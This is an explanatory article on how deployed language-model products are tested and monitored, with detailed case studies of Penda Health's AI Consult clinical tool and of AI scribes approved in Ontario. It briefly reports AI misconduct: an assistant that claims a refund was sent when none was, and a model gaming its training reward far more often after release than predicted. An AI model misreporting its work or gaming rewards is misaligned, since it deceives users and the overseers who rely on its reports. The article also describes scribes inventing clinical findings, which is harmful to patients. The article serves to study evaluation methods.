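# What deployed language models in healthcare, law and customer service show about how such models are tested

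## Testing before release and monitoring in use

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. Over the past few years, hospitals, courts, law firms and shops have built these models into products that write clinical notes, answer legal questions and handle customer complaints. Pre-release testing is any check made before a product, or an update to it, reaches its ordinary users. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring the product's behaviour and effects while those users are using it. A product can pass its tests and still serve its users badly, partly because of what it consists of.

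### The model and the product

When a customer types a question into a shop's support chat, other software adds instructions from the shop's developers before the question reaches the model. These instructions cover which tone to use, which subjects to avoid and when to hand over to a person. In many products, a search program also attaches passages that seem relevant from the shop's own documents, such as the returns policy, so that the model can answer from them. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model then writes a reply, which a filter may block before the chat window displays it. An employee may or may not be there to correct it. If the search retrieved last year's policy, the customer gets a wrong answer even when the model reports that policy accurately.

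A score for the model alone describes only one component of a deployed system. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, advises them to assess the system they will use. Benchmark results can also reflect more than the model. *BenGER* (2026) reports results from the benchmark of the same name, which tests legal reasoning in German law. The models were tested through their suppliers' interfaces, where safety filters occasionally blocked a legal question as prohibited content.

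Test results also depend on the people who use the software. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) put 396 questions from a well-known multiple-choice exam for models to two models, both directly, with the whole question pasted in, and through paid participants who had to chat with the model to find the answer. The stronger model led the weaker by 25 percentage points when asked directly, but by only 9 points when participants did the asking, or 5 when they had first tried the question on their own. Participants sometimes phrased things ambiguously, which lowered accuracy, but they also caught some of the models' mistakes, and the weaker model made more of those. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the size of the effect may well have changed, though there is less reason to think that either mechanism has disappeared.

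Failures are also hard to fix because these systems combine several parts. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, in fields from healthcare to policing. Teams often had plenty of test results but could not tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the document search or the model, so they did not know what to fix.

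### Operational requirements

An operational requirement is something a system must do where it is actually used. A clinic's note-taking tool must keep every "no" and "not" that the doctor spoke; an engineer on a healthcare speech system told van der Maden and colleagues that "one word wrong can negate the rest of the entire clinical report". A court's assistant for people without a lawyer must give that court's current filing fee. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes a sample test in which a shop's refund assistant must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation. The guide also distinguishes the transcript of a conversation from its outcome, since an assistant can write that the money is on its way when the shop's database shows no refund.

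A requirement becomes testable once somebody has decided how to measure it and what counts as a pass. For example, the requirement that a model be "accurate about fees" could be measured by the share of fee questions it answers correctly, with a pass mark of 99 in 100. Somebody has to justify that pass mark, given the harm a wrong fee does to the person who relied on it.

### Kinds of pre-release testing

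A test set is a fixed list of inputs used to compare versions of a system by grading their answers. A benchmark is a published test set on which developers score many models. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) describes a benchmark as having four parts: material to read, an instruction, a reference answer and a scoring method. In one item, the model reads a note about a 70-year-old man with badly controlled blood pressure and must give his score on a bleeding-risk scale. The only accepted answer is "4".

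Benchmarks are cheap to run and give every model the same test. But the questions can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score, and the test may have little to do with the model's job. Stanford HAI likens judging clinical readiness by exam results to judging a driver by the written test, and cites a review which found that only 5% of evaluations of medical language models used real patient data. Low scores can also mislead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, partly because the grading program rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…"; after researchers fixed the test and made the software around the model less restrictive, it scored 95%. Several practitioners in the interview study used public rankings to shortlist models. None ran a full benchmark suite to judge a finished product, and one called such suites "bordering on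 useless" for that purpose.

An organisation's own test set resembles the real work more closely. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, such as those in the support queue, and including both cases where the system should act and cases where it should not. Staff can rerun the set after every change to help catch updates that break something, but it covers only the cases somebody thought to include. A model can also answer the same question differently each time, so passing a test once is weak evidence that it will pass reliably. A system that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

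In an expert trial, professionals use the system or grade its output before release. A lawyer will notice when a real judgment is cited for something the court never held, but a program that only looks up the citation would miss the error. Fifteen of the 19 interviewees worked with experts in some way like this. Twelve started with what they called "vibe checks", a looser method in which a developer tries the system and forms an impression. Experts are slow and expensive, disagree with each other, and get through perhaps a few hundred cases. They are also likely to phrase questions better than actual users, such as a worried tenant.

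Red-teaming means trying to make the system fail. Testers lie to it, provoke it, and ask for things it should refuse. They learn which failures are possible but very little about how common those failures will be, because most customers do not behave like that.

An A/B test gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. It falls between testing before release and monitoring in use, since only one group has the update. Because the groups are random, a clear difference in, say, completed orders is probably due to the version. The test takes days or weeks of traffic, and the results show little about why people behaved differently. The team can also choose the wrong measure. Users may come back to an assistant because they like its answers, but an answer they like can still contain a hallucination, which is a statement the model presents as fact that its sources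 or the world do not support.

### Kinds of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on the experience of about 200 outside experts and on that of staff from more than ten US federal agencies. It describes monitoring as a necessary complement to testing because models vary in their output and no laboratory reproduces the variety of real use. Its longest lists, however, are of obstacles to monitoring.

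Logs automatically record what goes into a model and what comes out. Staff can use them to count requests, delays, breakdowns and hand-overs to a human across all traffic, at little cost. They usually cannot tell from a log whether an answer was right, because nobody has prepared correct answers to customers' new questions. The records may also be spread across several systems, and a supplier may change the model without the knowledge of the organisation using it. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) raises the second possibility for hospitals.

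In sampled human review, staff read and judge some of the logged conversations. If they choose the sample at random, the share of bad answers in it directly estimates the share in the whole service. Reviewers get tired, and they need something to check against. For example, a clinical note can contain errors that reviewers notice only when they compare it with the recording of the consultation.

A model grader is a language model used to score the output of another system, and it can score far more conversations than any team of reviewers. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) summarises evidence that graders agree with human preferences at high rates but favour longer answers and are affected by the order in which two answers appear. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) cites an analysis in which an average of 48.4% of grading set-ups reversed their verdict when the researchers swapped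 the two answers. Graders therefore need testing against human judgments of the same material. Kellogg and colleagues propose that graders screen everything and that people review the flagged cases. This saves labour, but reviewers also need to read a random sample of the unflagged cases to find errors that the grader misses.

User complaints reveal problems that nobody foresaw. Seventeen of the 19 interviewees collected feedback, often with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but several doubted its worth. One, who worked on legal research, said that a thumbs-down does not show which of many possible errors occurred. Users choose whether to respond, and unhappy users respond more. Complaints also cannot give a failure rate, because there is no reliable total to divide them by. Medicine has long had the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Exploring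 the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that official guidance advises against calculating frequencies from such reports. Complaints about language models can also come too late, because somebody who receives a fluent, wrong answer about a legal deadline has no reason to complain until the deadline has passed.

Outcome tracking follows what happens to the people served, such as whether patients recovered or whether the court accepted the form. Process measures cover how the work was done, such as the quality of the clinical note. Outcomes are the purpose of the service, but they are the hardest thing to measure. They become known late and are often recorded by another organisation. They also have many causes besides the software, so it is difficult to tell what effect the tool had without a comparison group.

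### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a team tries 100 cases and finds no failure. How bad could the system still be? Let *p* be the chance that it fails on any one case, and suppose the cases are independent. The chance of a clean run of *n* cases is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

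*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. They described it as valid for *n* above 30.

With 100 clean cases the limit is 3% (2.95% without the approximation). A service that handles 1,000 requests a day could therefore be failing about 30 times a day, and the test would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of coming out clean. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the team cannot yet rule out 30. It would need about 3,000 clean cases to bring the limit down to one failure a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model may respond safely throughout a small trial and then reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. Even after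 a clean trial of 10,000 conversations, the limit is 300 failures per million.

The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed each failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical harms, recommends asking how thorough the search for harms was whenever a study reports none. If reviewers catch only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6%, or 60 failures a day.

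Above all, the 100 cases have to be a random sample of real traffic, because *p* is the failure rate in the population the cases came from. If developers wrote them, *p* is the failure rate on questions that developers write. If a tenth of real requests are of a kind the test set lacks (such as two questions in one message, or a language nobody on the team speaks) and the system fails on half of these, there would be 50 failures a day, well above the supposed limit of 30, but every run of the test would still show no failures.

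Some direct evidence shows how much the choice of test cases matters. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took a representative sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. They then compared how often the model misbehaved in this test with how often it did after release. Among types of banned content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. Using prompts chosen because they had provoked misbehaviour before gave correct predictions 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

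Even a random sample does not guarantee a good forecast. Overall, the method predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming they would match the previous model's. In the worst case, it predicted 1.7 instances per 100,000 of one way of gaming the training reward, and the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of that error to differences between the test environment and the live product, even though the test used real conversations.

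### How much a published report can establish

Outsiders learn about deployed systems from reports that vary widely in strength as evidence. Press accounts are normally the weakest evidence of whether a system helped or harmed the people it served. Journalists can prove that a failure happened, sometimes with only a screenshot, but they rarely know how many conversations went well. The failures they hear about are also not a fair sample. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues complained that incident monitoring depends on news coverage and that companies have little incentive to report. A company's own postmortem, its published analysis of what went wrong, draws on logs that no outsider has, but the company decides what to leave out. An official audit is stronger evidence than a postmortem because auditors can demand documents and have less reason to flatter the product. However,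 auditors more often examine how an organisation chose and checked a system than what happened to its users.

A before-and-after study compares results from before and after the tool was introduced, but other changes over that time, such as in staffing or the season, can be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Other non-randomised studies compare users with non-users, who may have differed from the start. For example, doctors who volunteer for new software may already have been quicker with their notes. A randomised trial addresses both problems by assigning the tool at random. A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole groups, such as all the patients of one clinician, which suits a tool that clinicians cannot easily switch on for one patient and off for the next. Even a good trial covers only one version of a product in one setting. The rule of three also applies, so even if none of 3,000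 patients is seriously injured, the risk could still be one in a thousand.

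## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: fewer errors on paper, no measured gain for patients

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has gathered most of these kinds of evidence about one tool, from a small internal audit to a cluster-randomised trial. The tool, AI Consult, reads what a clinician has typed into a patient's electronic record and comments on it. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who in Kenya study for three years and complete a supervised internship. They then diagnose and prescribe on their own, for patients of any age with almost any complaint. AI Consult had to catch their mistakes while they could still correct them, without slowing down clinics that together receive more than 1,000 visits a day.

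Penda had previously used decision-support software built on fixed decision trees, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Together with other quality work, that system raised adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. But the trees covered only some common conditions, whereas a language model can comment on any visit.

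### Version 1: a clean audit and a button

Version 1 went live in February 2024. A clinician who wanted advice clicked a button in the record and chose a type of reply, such as a full consultation, a one-paragraph summary or a treatment plan. The software then sent the details of the visit, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before the launch, Penda's technology team had red-teamed the tool and tried it on representative cases. According to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026), the team learned at this stage that overly detailed instructions made the model's replies less accurate and less useful.

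Early in the rollout, Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases, scoring each reply from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). One record contained too little to judge. Of the other 99 replies, 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3, so the team found nothing unsafe. By the rule of three, the true rate of harmful replies could still have been as high as about 3%.

A larger review of the same version found more than that. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had 30 Kenyan physicians examine 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), most often an inappropriate medicine, and rated 37 (2.5% of all visits) as major concerns and the rest as minor. They also found hallucinations in 3.4% of replies. In one, the model read "FGC",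 a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If 7.8% of replies were harmful by the audit's standard, an audit of 99 replies would find no harmful ones about once in 3,000 tries (0.922⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0003). If only the major concerns counted, this would happen about once in 12. The standards probably differed, and the samples did too. Penda's staff did the audit soon after launch. The later review used physicians from outside the quality team and covered only the longest type of reply, where a model has more chances to make mistakes. Its count of major concerns is also unreliable, because one reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 and a later check found that many were judgement calls. Most involved a failure to correct something already in the clinician's notes.

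In the same review, clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations, at least in part, but only 22% of the beneficial ones. The check on the major concerns suggests a partial explanation for this gap. When the model's advice matches a mistake the clinician has already made, the clinician "adopts" the advice by doing nothing, whereas good advice usually requires a change. Agweyu and colleagues report that follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

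In many visits, clinicians did not ask for advice. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used version 1 in about 60% of visits. Obong'o and colleagues found lower use in the logs they analysed, rising from 4% of visits in the first month to 47% after eight months. In interviews, some clinicians said they kept the tool for complex or unclear cases. That is a sensible way to save time, but a clinician who is wrong about a case that looks familiar will not ask for advice. Clinicians' ratings did not reveal the harmful advice either. They rated 31% of replies and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs-up, over a period that included the three months of the physicians' review.

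### Version 2: alerts in the background

Penda responded by removing the button in version 2, introduced in January 2025, which checks every visit automatically and shows the result as a colour. Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the decision or leave it as it was.

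The designers first had to decide when the software should call the model. They considered checking a visit only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or the pharmacy. In testing, this was too late, because clinicians had often already told the patient the next steps and found it awkward to change them. Penda chose to run the check whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moves to another part of the record.

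This trigger could cause a loop of alerts. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was still writing the clinical notes, the software treated the click that dismissed the alert as a sign that the notes were finished, and sent the unfinished text to the model. The model could then return another red alert, and dismissing that one started the cycle again. Penda's testers found the loop before release, and engineers stopped such clicks from triggering a check.

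The other difficulty was deciding how serious a problem had to be to trigger a red alert. If the tool interrupts too often over small things, clinicians begin to dismiss its alerts unread, which is known as alert fatigue. Penda set the thresholds in its written instructions to the model, which defined each colour and gave examples. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert, since a clinician can hardly choose tests without them. Gaps in the patient's history did too at first. These alerts were often reasonable, but acting on all of them would have drastically changed how Penda's staff write notes, so the team relaxed the rule. The team added the green tick because testing showed that without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

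### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in what Penda called shadow mode, in which the software recorded the model's verdicts but did not display them. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not, across a reported 39,849 visits. (Their tables add up to 39,579. The announcement, OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), has 20,859 visits in the group with the tool where the paper has 20,589, so somebody probably swapped two digits. The slip is too small to matter.)

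The first month, an induction period, revealed faults that the tests had missed. The tool was slow because the model took much longer to reply when many clinicians used it at once. Penda's staff noticed this only when they sat with clinicians during real visits. They rewrote the code and brought the average reply time below three seconds. The tool also raised alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Some clinicians wrote up their visits afterwards, so a patient could be collecting medicines before the model had received the prescription.

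Penda's managers also found that clinicians were ignoring red alerts. They tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the model's last verdict on some part of the visit was still red. At the start this share was 35–40% in both groups, so displaying the alerts had made almost no difference. Penda could make this comparison only because of shadow mode. From March, managers coached clinicians individually, appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, and showed each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The share left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed around 40% among the rest.

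To measure the quality of care, OpenAI recruited 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about one. From March onwards, the group with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than the group without it. The AI Consult group also made 32% fewer errors in taking patients' histories and 10% fewer in choosing tests. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Combined with the percentages above, these rates imply that the physicians found diagnostic errors in roughly 35% of visits without the tool, and treatment errors in well over half.

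Such high rates raise the question of what the physicians were counting as errors. They judged visits from the notes without seeing the patients, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study. A fuller note can make care look better even when the patient receives the same treatment. Agreement between pairs of physicians on whether a visit contained an error was also low, between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement would only make a real difference between the groups harder to detect, but a shared preference for fuller notes could create a difference where none exists. Hiding the groups from the physicians does little to prevent this.

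During the induction month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, and the confidence interval included the possibility of no effect. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching for the later improvement. It may well have helped, but Penda had also made the tool faster and corrected its alerts by then, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the coaching.

Clinicians seemed to learn from the tool as well. At the start of the study, the model's first verdict on at least one part of the visit was red in 45% of visits by clinicians with AI Consult. By the end this had fallen to 35%, while the rate in the other group stayed at 45–50%. Since the first verdict comes before any advice on that part, the clinicians must have changed what they did or what they wrote down. Better care would lower the rate, but so would learning which details to record to avoid the pop-up. The colours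 partly matched the physicians' judgement. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the final colour for diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. For the choice of tests, however, the colour was unrelated to the error rate.

### Model graders and physicians

Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, grade the records using the same instructions the physicians had. On most measures, the models' grades showed a larger benefit than the physicians' did.

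| Fall in errors with AI Consult | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

The graders looked trustworthy on individual visits. For history-taking, GPT-4.1 came within one point of a physician's rating on a five-point scale 87% of the time, while two physicians came that close to each other 78% of the time. But a grader that agrees with physicians on most visits can still exaggerate the difference between two groups if its remaining errors mostly favour one of them.

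A model grader may favor notes by clinicians who used AI Consult. AI Consult is itself a language model that reads notes and flags missing information, so clinicians who use it may learn to write notes that a language model rates well. Another model from the same company then grades those notes. Korom and colleagues raise this possibility, citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Model graders' known tendency to score longer text higher would favor the same notes. The usual check against human ratings should therefore cover clinicians with and without AI Consult, and compare the size of the effect as well as the agreement on single cases.

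### Patients in the 2025 study

Penda's staff telephone patients eight days after a visit to ask how they are. In the group with AI Consult, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.23). Only about 39% of patients answered, and the study was too small to detect an effect of this size. The answers also may not closely reflect the quality of care. Patients were less likely to look for care elsewhere when a physician had judged their medicines inappropriate (7.9%) than when the medicines were all appropriate (12.3%), perhaps because they had received the antibiotic they came for.

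Staff also filed 12 safety reports, seven about patients in the group with the tool and five about patients in the other group. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the model's advice had caused harm. One patient died in each group, and in both cases the model had issued red alerts that might have helped. The clinician in the group without the tool could not see the alerts because the model was running in shadow mode. In the group with the tool, an infant with low blood oxygen died early in the induction period, after the model had recommended giving oxygen. Red alerts did not yet display reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. A test of the model alone would have counted the infant's case as a success because the advice was sound.

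OpenAI paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis and writing. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI. Random assignment and blinding limit how far the company's interest could have shaped the results, and the analysis code is public, though the patient records are not. The authors still chose what to emphasize, and the abstract leads with the fall in errors without mentioning patients' recovery, which the paper reports later.

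### The 2026 trial

A few days after that study ended, a team mostly from outside Penda began a trial designed to measure patient outcomes. Three Penda employees co-wrote both studies, and two of the trial's investigators held stock options in Penda. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

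Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

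Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The odds are the probability that treatment fails divided by the probability that it doesn't, and a ratio below 1 means lower odds with the tool. The adjusted estimate therefore favours AI Consult, although its raw failure rate was slightly higher.

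The likely reason is that the two groups attended different clinics. The researchers randomised officers, and officers do not all see the same number of patients or work in the same places. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, a group with more patients from those clinics will have more failures whatever the tool does. An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go:

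| | With the tool: failures / patients | Without it: failures / patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 / 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 / 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 6 / 1,000 (0.6%) | 24 / 3,000 (0.8%) |
| Both | 96 / 4,000 (2.4%) | 64 / 4,000 (1.6%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, yet the combined failure rate is higher with it because most patients seen with the tool attended the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's analysis adjusts for it by estimating how clinics and officers differ, in effect comparing like with like. The article does not report which clinics had more failures, so this explanation is inferred from the uneven numbers. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

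The adjusted figure is the better guide to the tool's effect, but it does not show a benefit. It amounts to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 13 fewer to one more. Public accounts of the trial chose different numbers. The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, gives the raw 2.2% and 2.0%. Michigan Public's radio report, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), gives the adjusted odds ratio as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. A reader who saw only one of these accounts could get the direction of the result wrong.

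The trial was unlikely to show whether AI Consult helped patients unless the effect was very large. The researchers planned for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, and the result makes a halving unlikely. By the standard formula and the trial's own allowance for grouping patients by officer, detecting a relative fall of about 23% would take roughly 40,000 patients, four times as many as the trial enrolled. Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer still. They occurred in 14 patients in the AI Consult group and 17 in the control group, and Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations showing that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. The reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool, which is reassuring about common harms but, by the rule of three, not about rare ones.

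The panel reviewed notes from 2,000 visits and rated those with AI Consult higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. These are process measures, and the results agree with the 2025 study. The researchers found much less improvement when they counted particular decisions. Officers with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with fever, diagnose high blood pressure or refer malnourished children to a nutritionist. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed real improvements. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents.

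### Good advice and what officers did with it

In the trial, the panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the model's advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, neutral in 4.0%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's decision about the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases.

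Most of the advice was sound, but in most cases the officers used it badly. The researchers added no incentives to follow the advice, so the trial measured how the tool worked when officers were under no pressure to use it. In the 2025 study, by contrast, managers had tracked each clinician's record and coached those who ignored alerts. Neither result can therefore be substituted for the other, and a clinic that buys the tool without the coaching should expect results closer to the trial's.

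The 4.2% is hard to compare with the early audit, which found nothing unsafe in 99 replies. The audit covered version 1 and used visits in which a clinician had asked for advice. The trial's review covered version 2 and included only red alerts, which the model issued when it rated a problem as serious. Advice may be riskier in such cases, or safer because the mistake is obvious, and the rate among red alerts is weak evidence about the yellow and green verdicts. We can't conclude from this that the tool became less safe, but the comparison does show that the audit, even with randomly chosen cases, could give little assurance about the advice clinicians would later have to read.

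### Why patients showed no measured benefit

The investigators offer several explanations. Many people who visit a primary care clinic have illnesses that go away on their own, so a better decision often makes no difference that a phone call two weeks later would detect. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, which left less to improve. Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could pass on what they had learned. The earlier study may have added to this problem. It had ended only days before in nearly all the same clinics, and some officers in the control group may have learned from AI Consult during that study.

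Fourteen days is also a short time. In Michigan Public's story, Vyonne Njeri, an officer at Penda, described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. After a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, Njeri listened to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the alert, the boy would probably have gone home, recovered from the cold and counted as a treatment success. The trial's main measure could miss this kind of benefit, though one case cannot show how often that happens.

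All of these explanations assume that the decisions really improved, but a study in Nigeria gives some reason to doubt that better notes are good evidence of better decisions. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers at two clinics wrote a care plan for each patient and then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, then rated both plans without knowing which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and said the feedback was helpful. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests also showed no significant rise in the detection of malaria, anaemia or urinary infections.

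The two groups of physicians had different information. A physician reading a note can judge whether the plan fits the recorded symptoms, but not whether the health worker missed one. The model has the same limitation, so it can make a plan fit an incomplete record better, which a reader of that record will see as an improvement. The Nigerian tool was a prototype, used by staff with less training who did not treat the patients, so the result does not carry over directly to AI Consult. But the favourable findings in both Penda studies came from physicians reading notes, and neither study had a second clinician examine the same patients. The gap between notes and outcomes at Penda could therefore mean that better decisions had effects too small to measure, or that the decisions improved less than the notes did. The evidence fits either explanation, and both are probably partly true.

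Both Penda studies tested GPT-4o, in releases from August 2024 and May 2025. Much stronger models have since superseded it, so Agweyu and colleagues treat their result as a benchmark for its time. Whether a newer model would help patients more depends on why GPT-4o showed no measured gain. A better model will change little if the main obstacle is that officers do not act on sound advice, because the panel already found about 92% of the red-alert advice safe and appropriate. But if the advice looked sound only because the panel had not met the patients, a model that prompted officers to ask the questions they had missed could help more.

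## AI note-takers in Ontario: errors seen in testing and approved

An AI scribe writes the clinical note, whereas AI Consult comments on notes that clinicians have written themselves. CPSO, the regulator of Ontario's doctors, describes a scribe as a tool that captures a consultation and summarises it in a detailed note for the physician to review. Before recommending any of these products, Ontario's purchasing agency had medical professionals check sample notes from each vendor. They found errors in the notes of all 20 vendors that the agency then approved.

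### From conversation to note

A phone or computer in the consulting room records the conversation, and speech-recognition software transcribes it. A language model then rewrites the transcript as a note under the headings doctors use, such as symptoms, examination and treatment plan. Both the transcription and the rewriting can introduce errors. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it, and it becomes part of the patient's record. For *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, Glauser (2026) interviewed a geriatrician whose AI note-taker wrote that a patient from Iran came from Iraq, and that a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week did not drink. The geriatrician attributed both errors to the transcription and corrected them.

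A clinic needs the note to contain the right drug and dose, attribute each statement to the person who made it, and leave out anything nobody said. The note must also reflect any changes of mind during the conversation. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial scribes and found that two of them had recorded a treatment as given when the clinician had explicitly taken it back. To save the doctor time, the draft must also be quicker to check than a note is to write.

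### How Supply Ontario chose the vendors

Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency, designed the approval process with advice from the Ministry of Health, the provincial agency Ontario Health, and OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools. The resulting list of approved vendors took effect in April 2025, but doctors may still buy AI note-takers from vendors not on it. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reconstructs the process from the bids and the evaluators' comments.

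To qualify, a vendor declared that its product met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored the vendors that qualified. To score accuracy, it sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their own systems, out of the evaluators' sight, and sent back the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health compared the notes with the conversations.

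Supply Ontario did not ask for a live demonstration, so a vendor could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result. The auditors reported this as a risk but did not find that any vendor had done it. If a scribe produced a clean note on 30% of attempts, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one clean note (1 − 0.7⁵).

Even with that opportunity, the vendors submitted notes with serious mistakes. Twelve of the 20 approved systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented content, including referrals for therapy and blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six of them missed such details in both.

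One of the invented statements was "no masses found". It reads like a routine line in a medical note, but the recording contained no such finding. Another doctor who later reads it may wrongly believe that the patient has already been examined and decide that no examination is needed.

The 40 notes came from only two recorded conversations, too few to estimate how often a scribe makes mistakes in practice. A single unclear drug name could have caused most of the 12 drug errors. The evaluators also had no human-written notes from the same recordings, so they could not tell whether the scribes did worse than a busy doctor would have. Still, a small test is more informative when it finds failures, and a wrong drug in the notes of more than half the vendors was a good reason to test further before approving them.

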